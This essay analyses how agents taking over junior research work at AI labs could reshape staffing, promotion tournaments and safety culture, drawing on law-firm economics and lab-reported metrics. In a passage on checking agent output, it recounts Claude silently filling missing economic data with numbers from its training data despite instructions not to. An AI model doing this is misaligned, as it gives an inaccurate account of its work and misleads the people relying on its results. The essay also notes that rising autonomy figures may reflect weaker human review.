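# How automating junior research work could change the organization and safety culture of AI labs

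## Junior work in an AI lab, and how much of it agents now do

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Much like law firms and consultancies, they divide their work between senior and junior staff. Senior researchers choose problems, judge results and are responsible for others' work. Junior researchers, who may be interns, new graduates, or early-career engineers or scientists, mostly carry out tasks that someone else has defined. During 2026 the labs gave a fast-growing share of those tasks to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program or running an experiment, with little human input.

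AI labs draw their future senior staff from their juniors. If agents do the routine work and a lab needs fewer juniors, this may affect how it staffs projects, whom it promotes, how many people understand its systems, and whether anybody objects when something looks unsafe. Much of the discussion of this change concerns how much faster labs could improve their models. There is little direct evidence on the organizational effects, and the labs published most of it themselves. Law and consulting firms have a far longer record, because they have depended on large numbers of juniors for generations, but it concerns people working under people and applies only partly to agents.

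### From an idea to a change in a model

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. In the United States they rely on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs by task. Its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to be much use for AI research, so the research group Epoch AI drew up a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

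Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better about physics if its training data included more worked solutions. First, someone decides whether the idea deserves staff time and computing power that other projects could also use. In the design phase, people turn the idea into a plan and an engineering specification, including which solutions to use, how many, and what to compare them with. They then build the experiment by writing the code and assembling the dataset. In the run phase, they train one small model with the new data and one without it, on a cluster of processors that somebody has to keep working. Next, they analyze the two models' answers to judge whether the difference is real or an accident of the test. Finally, they communicate the finding to whoever decides about the next step, and the cycle begins again at a larger scale.

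If the idea survives, engineers merge it into a core training run, the long and expensive run that produces the lab's next main model. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes much the same research process at the company. Its researchers also have to write evaluations and catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

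Epoch AI sorted the work by kind, not by rank, so we have to infer which parts juniors do. If juniors are people who carry out tasks that others have defined, most of their work is building, running and analyzing. They write the script that cleans the data, watch a training run overnight, find out why a test failed and draw the plots. Seniors do most of the deciding. Both do design work, with a senior sketching the experiment and a junior working out its details. This division is adequate as a rough guide, though in practice a second-year engineer with a good idea can redirect a project.

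OpenAI drew a similar line when it defined its target, an "automated research intern," as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the goal to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted such a system by September 2026. In the September post, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, and it now aims for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Several days of a skilled researcher's work is a large task for an intern, but the definition covers only tasks and omits an intern's role as someone the lab might hire.

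### What the labs have reported

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, where a workday is eight hours. In May, total agent runtime was still lower than total human working time. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counted anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so these figures cover senior and junior staff together.

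OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by Epoch AI's phases, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In January, most of the tokens went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably the monitoring of runs and help with technical questions that researchers would once have taken to a colleague. Attendance at some teams' help sessions has fallen. High-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens.

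Earlier evidence from Anthropic fits this pattern. In an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, the most common uses of the company's model, Claude, were fixing errors in code and understanding the company's existing code (Anthropic, 2025). *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by general users of the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who had more expertise in the subject. Most of these users do not work in AI labs, but if the same holds there, senior staff get more out of an agent than junior staff do, which gives a lab a reason to have senior staff direct its agents.

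OpenAI reported in the September post that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that people still had to steer them. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed on 18 November, using a revised method that counted only tasks the agents completed without help. The estimated success rate for tasks that would take a human two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported. Spending also rose, to a median of $2,400 per researcher per day and $23,000 at the 90th percentile.

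The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software through which a finished model answers its users. Both seem like work a lab could give an early-career engineer. A plausible reason for the gap is that someone watching a run mostly looks for known signs of trouble, while new serving code has to fit into a large system without slowing it down. A lab might therefore stop needing juniors to watch its runs long before it stops needing them to write serving code.

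Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a set of public indicators, one of which tracks how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of such work inside the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Reuters reported the 26% figure on the day Anthropic published it, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

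"Leads" is a technical term here that Anthropic took from Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from 0, where people do not use AI, to 5, where AI works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

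### What the figures count

A runtime figure such as 3.1 agent-workdays counts hours. It means just under 25 hours of agent activity for each eight-hour human day, which a researcher can reach by running four agents in parallel for a little over six hours. Six hours of work on a hopeless approach count as much as six hours that end in a discovery. According to eWeek's article, the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

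Spending has the same defect and others. OpenAI cautioned that the increase could reflect a shift to more expensive models or changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity. Its experiment counts are also hard to interpret. In August 2026 each active experimenter ran more experiments than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

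Success rates come closer to showing how much junior work agents do, but they depend on how OpenAI measured them. For the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine sessions in which researchers had given tasks to agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI then excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Outcomes are probably hardest to establish for vague, exploratory tasks. If so, the published rates mainly describe better-defined research tasks.

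Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at. OpenAI gave this warning about its own comparison of March with October. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if agents never improved. Suppose they always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. The overall success rate is 38.5% if a quarter of the delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, and 65.5% if those proportions are reversed. Agents probably did improve between March and October, because other measures of their ability rose over the same months, but the doubling from 23% to 46% is not a reliable measure of how much.

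It is also easy to underestimate agents from these rates. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, stated that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks, but that 75% includes any task that an agent finished after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September figures suggest that such cases are common.

Anthropic used a different procedure for the 26%, described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and arranged them in a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how far AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The result is a Claude model's judgement of Claude's role, weighted by human working time. It also depends on where one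 draws the line between levels 3 and 4. When an engineer who used to approve each step starts approving only the result, the task moves from "collaborates" to "leads", even if the agent does the same work as before. Some of the rise since February may therefore come from people checking the agents' work less closely. For safety culture, that would be as important as a change in what the agents can do.

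METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the pace of progress at Anthropic, though not the division of labor, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that, on tasks with clear goals, the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. According to a summary by Globaia, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

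None of these numbers measures the value of the research, but OpenAI also interviewed people about it. The interviewees criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", The Rundown AI reported. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. The division between humans who think of tasks and agents that carry them out may therefore not last long, and describing junior work as the part that agents take over could soon be too narrow.

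In a survey of 101 people for the same post, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show which colleagues respondents had in mind.

The figures also don't measure understanding, since a task counts as a success whether or not anyone at the lab can explain why the solution works. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post proposing a wider set of indicators, argues that no single metric perfectly tracks the extent or effects of automation, and recommends combining several. Some of these would be organizational, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital rather than labor. That share would show how much a lab spends on people, but not whether its junior staff is shrinking. Measuring that would require headcounts by seniority, which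 the figures above do not include.

### What else juniors do

Leverage, the number of juniors or agents working under each senior, helps describe what a lab might lose. A law firm with twenty partners and sixty associates has a leverage of three. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 compares agent runtime with the labor of the whole research organization, including juniors, so it does not measure leverage. Its agent-workdays are also amounts of computation, while a law firm's associates are people who may become partners in ten years.

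In a promotion tournament, juniors compete for a few senior places and the firm judges them against one another. The prospect of promotion can motivate even juniors who will not get it to work hard. The tournament also gives the firm several years to watch how each candidate works.

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organization look for hazards, report them and are listened to. A lab can have excellent written rules and still have a poor safety culture if an engineer who sees something odd in a training run expects that mentioning it will only cause trouble.

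When a junior watches a training run overnight, the lab gets a monitored run, which agents now supply unaided most of the time. But the junior is also learning what a healthy run looks like and showing a senior how well they handle a dull job. They may read the logs closely enough to notice something nobody had asked about, and they may say the next morning that the run should stop. A lab that employs juniors for their output also gets people who train, compete, look at details and sometimes object, mostly without having planned to. It is an open question what happens to these other functions once the output no longer depends on juniors.

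## How firms earn from junior staff, and what happens when agents take their place

A law firm makes money on a junior lawyer because it charges clients more for the lawyer's time than the lawyer costs. The partners, who own the firm, share the difference. David Maister, a consultant to professional firms, gave the standard account in *Managing the Professional Service Firm* (1993), which breaks a partner's income into three factors:

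profit per partner = margin × revenue per head × heads per partner

Margin is profit as a share of revenue, and "heads" means everyone who does client work, partners included, so heads per partner equals leverage plus one. The formula is true of every firm by definition, because revenue and headcount cancel when you multiply the terms, leaving profit divided by the number of partners. A partner therefore can't use it to decide whether to hire another junior, but it does separate the ways a firm can make money.

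### One associate per partner, or four

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that each partner at a law firm brings in $1.2 million a year in fees for their own work, and each associate, or junior lawyer, brings in $600,000. An associate costs the firm $400,000 in pay and overheads. A partner costs $200,000 in overheads and takes a share of the profit instead of a salary.

| Per partner | One associate | Four associates | Agents doing the work of four associates |
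|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8m | $3.6m | $3.6m |
| Costs | $0.6m | $1.8m | $0.6m |
| Profit | $1.2m | $1.8m | $3.0m |
| Margin | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| Revenue per head | $900,000 | $720,000 | $3.6m |
| Heads per partner | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Raising leverage from 1 to 4 increases the partner's profit by half, because each associate adds $200,000, provided the partner can find enough work for them. Margin and revenue per head both fall, so a manager who looked only at margin would wrongly conclude that the firm was in decline.

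If agents can do an associate's work for $100,000 and clients keep paying the old fees, the partner makes $3 million with no associates, as the last column shows. Clients are unlikely to keep paying those fees once rival firms have the same agents. If the fee for an associate's worth of work fell below $300,000, half its old level, the partner would earn less than with four human associates. A law firm's partners therefore have a reason to be wary of agents even if the agents work perfectly.

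Maister also argued that the right leverage depends on the kind of work. In what he called "brains" work, clients bring problems that nobody has solved before, and seniors have to do most of the work themselves. In "procedure" work, the solutions are well known, and one partner can supervise many juniors who apply them. "Grey hair" work, which draws on experience of similar cases, falls in between. A frontier lab does brains work that depends on a great deal of procedure, such as cleaning data and watching training runs. If agents take over the procedure first, Maister's account implies that the lab will end up staffed like a brains practice. Its staffing would form a diamond, with fewer juniors than seniors, instead of the pyramid of a traditional law firm.

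### How many workers one senior can support

In the model that the economist Luis Garicano set out in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), seniors' limited time keeps a partner from hiring associates indefinitely. The arithmetic above leaves out this limit. Workers in the model meet many routine problems and a few rare ones. Teaching every worker to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so workers learn the common solutions and pass everything else up to someone who knows more.

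Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and let h be the senior's time for each problem passed up, measured against the time in which a worker meets one problem. A group of n workers sends up n(1 − F) problems, which take up nh(1 − F) of the senior's time. The senior is fully occupied when that product reaches 1, which gives

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and h is 0.25, so each problem a worker passes to a senior takes two hours of the senior's eight-hour day. If workers solve 80% of their problems, twenty workers pass on four a day, which fills the senior's day. If they solve 90%, forty workers pass on four a day, so the team handles twice as many problems without taking more of the senior's time.

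If agents replace the workers, the same equation describes how much a better model is worth to a lab. Improvements are worth most when the agents are already good. Raising F from 90% to 95% doubles n again, to 80, while gains at low values of F raise n much less. If F is OpenAI's estimated success rate for tasks of two to four hours and h is still 0.25, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October moves n only from 5.2 to 7.4. For monitoring training runs, where OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time, n is 19, and for writing serving code, where they succeeded 25% of the time, it is 5.3. These numbers are illustrations, because no lab has published a value for h, and it surely differs between watching a run and fixing a server. But if the equation is roughly right, the number of people a lab needs could change modestly for years and then change by a very large amount within months.

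Strictly, n counts tasks per senior, and it equals the number of workers only if each worker does one task a day. An agent that does four tasks a day takes four times as much of a senior's attention, so ten agents take as much as the forty workers and do the same amount of work. This is another reason OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday cannot be used as n.

Garicano's workers know when they are stuck, but agents sometimes give no sign that they are. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave an example on the podcast *Odd Lots* in June 2026. The Transcript Desk published an edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. McCrory had asked Claude to collect economic data from several public agencies, and had repeatedly asked it not to write numbers in by hand. When Claude could not get the figures from before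 2019, it filled the gap with numbers from its training data and did not mention the problem. A graduate student who couldn't find the data would probably have asked him about it.

So the senior also has to check work that looks finished, and the equation needs another term. Let c be the share of a day that the senior spends checking each task an agent reports as complete. Then

n = 1 / (h(1 − F) + cF)

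If c is 0.02, or about ten minutes, n falls from 20 to 15 when agents solve 80% of their tasks, and from 40 to 23 when they solve 90%. Even if agents solved every task, n could not exceed 50, because the checks alone would fill the day. Once agents are good enough, a lab gains more from halving the time spent on checks than from halving the agents' failures. It can reduce checking time by building better review tools or by checking less carefully.

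When agents multiply the work of junior staff, other resources besides senior staff's time can run short. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs its public-benefit work, described a related bottleneck at the company in the same podcast. Its engineers produced roughly eight times more code in 2026 than in the years 2021 to 2024. This overwhelmed the continuous-integration system, which helps engineers add new code to the shared codebase, and the human engineers turned to repairing it.

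Juniors may still be needed under Garicano's model, because agents can also raise F for human juniors by answering their questions. In Anthropic's research on its own staff, one employee said that junior people "don't come to me with questions as often." If a junior with an agent passes half as many problems to a senior, the senior can support twice as many juniors. The model predicts that seniors will direct more work. Whether people or agents do that work depends on what each costs, and on whether a junior who directs agents achieves anything that the senior could not achieve by directing the agents without the junior.

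### Where a lab differs from a law firm

A law firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when an agent does in ten minutes what used to take an associate two days. AI labs sell access to models and don't bill customers for the hours spent building them. A lab that replaces a junior researcher with an agent loses no fees, and if the agent is faster, the lab may finish its next model sooner. That gives labs less reason than law firms to protect junior jobs.

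Speed matters a great deal to AI labs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop," meaning that AI improves the next AI. By his account, Anthropic warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with such a plan may not want to save on staff. A law firm has only as much work as its clients bring, but a lab always has more experiments to try, so it could keep its juniors, give them agents and do more research.

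The labs' costs are also very different. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. Together these were 70% of the total, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, its largest expense. Its adjusted operating margin for the first half of the year was 10%.

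In Maister's terms, that is a thin margin and a very high revenue per head. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees when it sold shares in November 2026. Even if it already had that many in the spring, its revenue for that one quarter was about $2.2 million per employee. Epoch AI points out that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry, and in this one processors generate much of the revenue. The 10% margin also leaves out pay in shares, a large part of what Anthropic's staff receive, so it can't show whether experienced staff are cheap or expensive for the work they do.

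Agents, unlike associates, take up scarce computing capacity. They run on the same kind of processors as training runs and customers' requests, so giving researchers more agents leaves less capacity for other uses unless some was idle. Much of a lab's spending on computing is also fixed in advance. Tully counted $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. A law firm can shrink in a bad year by letting associates go, but a lab would still owe most of its computing bill, and staff would be one of the few large costs it could cut. This is an inference from the contracts, since no lab has faced this situation yet.

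Expensive computing also makes good judgement more valuable. In OpenAI's November figures, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A researcher who chose experiments well enough to use a fifth less would save $120,000 a year. The same reduction would save more than $1 million for a researcher at the 90th percentile, who uses nearly ten times as much. Savings of this size could justify a very high salary. They also give a lab a reason to put agents under experienced people and to be careful about whom it lets direct them.

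Associates work long hours in return for a yearly pay rise and a chance of partnership. A firm with many associates has few partnerships to offer, so it has to keep growing or see most of them leave. Agents need neither pay rises nor promotion. A better model also improves all of a lab's agents at once, while associates learn one at a time and may take what they learned to a competitor.

### Whom the labs say they hire

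At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he expected AI to start affecting entry-level jobs and internships that year. He thought he might see some of this at DeepMind, "maybe like a slowdown in hiring," according to the Forum's transcript. On the same stage, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he could "look forward to a time" when the company would need fewer people at the junior and then the intermediate level, and that Anthropic was thinking about how to handle that sensibly.

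Amodei was talking about the future and Hassabis about a feeling, and neither claimed that agents had already replaced juniors. The agents of that winter could not have replaced many people. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February. If hiring of juniors had slowed by January, managers were probably acting on what they expected agents to do within a year or two. That would have been reasonable, because an early-career hire takes about that long to become fully useful.

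By June, Clark was saying on *Odd Lots* that Anthropic's hiring had already come to look like a barbell. The company was hiring more senior people than before, because AI systems multiply the value of their ideas, and it often looked for young people who had grown up with the tools. According to The Transcript Desk's version of the interview, it was still hiring young people, but slightly fewer on some teams. A week later, in *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), an interview with the American magazine Reason, Clark explained that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before," a phrase that others have often repeated. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, goes much further than anything Clark said in either interview.

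The phrase fits Garicano's equation well. If a senior researcher's choices guide the work of forty agents instead of twenty, both the researcher and each good choice are worth about twice as much. Clark gave the example of a safety researcher who assigns each of nine Claude agents a different research area. The agents are very effective with that direction but tend to produce formulaic work without it.

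Agents can also take the place of colleagues from another profession, as happened on one of Clark's own teams. For a new group on AI and the rule of law, Anthropic had planned to hire engineers and then legal scholars. It hired only the scholars, because they could get most of the engineering they needed from Claude. The engineers would not necessarily have been junior. Maister's pyramid doesn't cover this case because it ranks people within a single profession.

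According to McCrory, economists applying to Anthropic used to download data and run the analysis themselves during the assessment. Anthropic now puts more weight on the senior-level skills of directing a model through a messy task and judging the result, for example by reviewing a proposed code change.

Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model, over a human research intern. The reporter had asked about OpenAI's progress towards an automated intern, at a conference where young researchers were queuing to meet the company's recruiters, and took the answer to mean that human internships would be in short supply. But Brown was comparing performance on tasks, and OpenAI could agree with him and still take interns to find future employees.

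All these people work for companies that sell agents, and customers are likely to buy more agents if they believe agents can do a junior's work. That is a reason to discount the bolder statements, but less of a reason to doubt Clark's "slightly fewer," which would do little to help sell agents.

Job advertisements might have provided a check that doesn't depend on executives. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the labs' open positions in early March. Research made up only 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. But they did not sort the positions by seniority. A small research share also doesn't show that agents had taken over research jobs, since the share falls when a company hires many salespeople. The number of advertisements is also an imprecise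 measure of hiring, because a single advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

### Fifty engineers out of 1,680

The most detailed figures come from Sebastian Cuadros, head of talent at the recruiting company Fonzi AI, who analyzed the LinkedIn profiles of 1,680 Anthropic engineers. They had worked for a median of 12.2 years before joining, and 44% had worked for more than 13, according to a summary in BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* and a second article on the same site. Only 50 had less than three years of experience. If we treat those 50 as the juniors and the 44% as the seniors, there are about fifteen seniors for every junior, a leverage of 0.07. Years of experience are a crude measure of rank, since an engineer with fifteen years may still work on tasks that someone else has defined, but no reasonable cutoff would make this group a pyramid, with more juniors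 than seniors.

This does not prove that agents have replaced Anthropic's juniors, because a lab has at least three other reasons to hire experienced people.

The first possible explanation for the low share of juniors is growth. The engineers in the sample had been at Anthropic for a median of ten months. BestHub reported that the company hired 686 of them in 2025 and another 455 by June 2026, which together is 68% of the sample. New graduates need someone with time to explain how things work, and many of the engineers who could do that were new themselves. A company growing this fast would want people who could start work with little help, whether or not it had agents. The share of juniors should recover when hiring slows if growth is the main cause, but not if agents are.

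Another is the kind of engineer that Anthropic needs. Some 40% of the sample had backgrounds in infrastructure, the databases, distributed systems and other software that keep a large online service running. The typical recruit had already built systems that had to survive sudden surges in traffic. People learn this mostly by being present when such systems fail, and few places other than large technology companies offer that experience, which helps explain why many of the engineers came from Google and its peers. A lab with rapidly rising sales would need such engineers in any case.

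But the infrastructure and agent explanations partly overlap. OpenAI's agents did badly at writing serving code, which is close to this kind of work. If Anthropic's agents have the same weakness, they would have reduced its need for people elsewhere but not in infrastructure, where it would still have had to hire. Either cause would then produce the same list of recruits, so nobody could tell from current staff's job titles which one was responsible.

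The third explanation is money. At the price Anthropic first sold its shares for, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and Fore reported an estimate that 598 employees, not counting the founders, held more than $100 million each. Early staff pull that average up, and someone hired in June 2026 could not have known the November price. But Anthropic could clearly offer more than almost any other employer. Such a company can hire people whom others spent a decade training. Most law firms cannot do this on any scale, which is one reason they train so many of their own lawyers. Money may even be the simplest of the three explanations, because it requires no theory of what juniors are for. It assumes only that experienced people are better on average and that a lab hardly needs to consider what they cost.

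The data cannot settle the question because Cuadros counted only the people who worked at Anthropic in mid-2026 and had no similar count from 2023, before agents could do much. If the median engineer already had 12 years of experience in 2023, agents changed nothing, but if the median was six, they may have changed a lot. Anyone with access to the same profiles could make a rough estimate by comparing people according to the year they joined, though this would miss engineers who had since left.

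The sample may also contain too few researchers. BestHub presented the results as a correction to the idea that Anthropic is a lab full of PhDs, but Anthropic states on its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff have PhDs. It also notes there that its engineers do a lot of research, which blurs the line between engineers and researchers. The count of juniors also depends on how Cuadros treated doctoral study. Someone hired straight from a PhD might list it on LinkedIn as five years as a research assistant, and so be counted as a mid-career hire.

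These figures show little sign of Clark's barbell, since people with under three years of experience make up 3% of the sample. Perhaps Clark had in mind other parts of the company, such as the policy and economics teams, or only the most recent recruits. The young end of the barbell may also just be very small. At Davos, Amodei instead forecast that the junior level would shrink first and the intermediate level after it. That would make an engineer with five years of experience safer than a graduate for now, whereas on Clark's view that engineer may have the least to offer.

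Of this evidence, only the executives' remarks compare hiring now with hiring earlier, and the most specific of them describes a small change on some teams. Agents have quite possibly made labs prefer experience somewhat more than before, and Clark is in a good position to know. But none of this evidence establishes that Anthropic ever had many junior staff. If it didn't, experienced engineers were cleaning the data and watching the training runs themselves, and those chores were the first work that agents took over.

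## Promotion as a contest among juniors

Elite New York law firms made partners of only about one in ten of the lawyers they hired, according to a 1992 estimate cited by Malhotra, Morris and Smets in *New career models in UK professional service firms*. Most of the others left after years of training and long hours, just as they were becoming most productive. Economists usually explain this seemingly poor bargain for both sides by arguing that the chance of partnership makes even the eventual losers work hard. If they are right, a lab that stops hiring juniors loses a source of motivation as well as their labor, but it also avoids whatever harm such contests do.

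### Two workers and one prize

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) noted that a vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, though their skills cannot have tripled overnight. Lazear and Rosen suggested that the president's salary mainly serves to motivate people in more junior positions, who all hope to earn it one day.

In their model, two workers compete. Worker j produces

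q<sub>j</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>j</sub>

where μ is the part that the worker controls, through effort and the skills they acquire, and ε is luck, which averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The employer sees only the total, q. Whoever produces more receives W<sub>1</sub> and the other receives W<sub>2</sub>, however close the result.

Worker j beats worker k if j's lead in effort is larger than k's lead in luck. Let g be the probability density of the difference in luck. One more unit of effort then raises j's chance of winning by g(μ<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>), and winning is worth W<sub>1</sub> − W<sub>2</sub>. Effort has a cost, C(μ), and each further unit costs more than the last, so j keeps adding effort until the cost of one more unit equals the expected gain. Two equally able workers will choose the same effort, which makes the difference between them zero and gives

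C′(μ) = (W<sub>1</sub> − W<sub>2</sub>) · g(0)

Each worker wins half the time, so luck alone determines the winner even though both worked hard. Only the gap between the prizes affects effort, so raising both prizes by the same amount makes the job more attractive but doesn't make anyone work harder.

The term g(0) reflects how likely the contest is to be close enough for a little more effort to decide it. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) = 1/(2σ√π). Doubling σ therefore halves the incentive, unless the firm also doubles the prize gap.

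Suppose we measure output in dollars and σ is $100,000. An extra $1,000 of expected output then raises a worker's chance of promotion by about 0.28 percentage points. If promotion is worth $354,000, that improvement is worth $1,000 to the worker, the same as the extra output is worth to the firm. The worker will therefore choose the same effort as someone paid directly for output, which is Lazear and Rosen's main result for workers who don't mind risk. If σ is $200,000, promotion has to be worth about $709,000 to produce the same effort.

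Firms might prefer a contest because it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. Lazear and Rosen noted that companies typically pay salespeople by results but make executives compete. Ranking also cancels out any luck that the contestants share, such as a harsh supervisor or a bad year for the whole firm. But a firm cannot keep widening the pay gap between winners and losers to make up for the luck they don't share, because many people dislike large gambles with their income. In Lazear and Rosen's numerical examples, the more risk-averse workers preferred payment by results once luck played more than a small part.

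### How agents could affect the ranking

Two juniors at a lab might each hand in a good analysis of a failed experiment, where one junior worked out what had gone wrong and the other relied on an agent to do so. A manager who sees only the reports may rank the juniors equally, or put the wrong one first.

This is noise in Lazear and Rosen's sense to the extent that agents help some juniors more than others for reasons unrelated to skill. If everyone uses the same model and it improves, everyone's output rises and the ranking stays the same. But OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, so a junior whose manager assigned them to monitoring could look much better than an equally able colleague assigned to serving code.

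Agents could also weaken the incentive without adding any luck. If a junior's output is aμ + ε, where a is how much their own effort affects the result, the condition becomes C′(μ) = a(W<sub>1</sub> − W<sub>2</sub>) · g(0), and halving a has the same effect as doubling σ. But a could also rise if agents magnify differences in skill. Anthropic's coding agent seems to do this, since it gets more done for expert users.

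Agents also leave detailed records. A manager who read the two juniors' sessions could see who had found the fault. Lazear and Rosen pointed out that a firm with a cheap, reliable way to observe effort should pay for effort instead of holding a contest. But reading transcripts takes seniors' time, which is already the scarce resource in a lab full of agents. The labs have published nothing that shows which of these effects is largest.

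### Why promotion makes a law firm grow

Galanter and Palay applied this theory to large American law firms in *Tournament of Lawyers* (1991). In *Large Law Firm Misery* (1999), they illustrated it with the meeting of David Dudley Field, a famous lawyer of 56 with more clients than he could serve, and Thomas Shearman, a new lawyer of 25 with none. Each had something the other needed, but either could cheat. An associate like Shearman could do as little as possible, leave once trained, or take the clients. A partner like Field could underpay an associate by pretending that the work was poor.

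Galanter and Palay argued that a promotion contest deals with both problems. The firm tells associates that it will promote a fixed share of each entering class to partner after a set number of years. The share could be anything from 10% to 90%. Associates can count the promotions even though they can't check how the partners grade them. Since the firm has to promote the same number whatever grades it gives, it saves nothing by marking everyone down and might as well choose the best. Under the traditional "up or out" rule, associates who aren't promoted then leave. *When Knowledge is an Asset* explains that rule differently, starting from the fact that a law firm's most valuable asset is what its lawyers know about its clients. A lab's researchers also know a great deal that rivals would pay for, but the lab owns processors and models that departing researchers cannot take with them.

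The contest has a side effect. A new partner soon has more work than one person can do and needs associates too, so the firm must replace the associate it promoted and hire others as well. If L is leverage, p the share of associates promoted in each round, and r the share of partners who retire, the partnership grows in each round by

pL − r

A firm with 100 partners and 300 associates has a leverage of 3. If, over seven years, it promotes one associate in five and one partner in five retires, it gains 60 partners and loses 20. It then has 140 partners, growth of about 5% a year, and needs 420 associates to restore its leverage. After four such rounds it would have 384 partners and more than 1,100 associates. To stay the same size with a leverage of 3, it could promote only one associate in fifteen, so each associate would have a third of the chance of becoming a partner.

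By the same formula, if agents replaced most of the juniors and left one for every five seniors (a leverage of 0.2), the firm could promote every junior and still only replace the partners who retired. The competition would move from promotion to hiring, with many graduates applying for very few junior posts.

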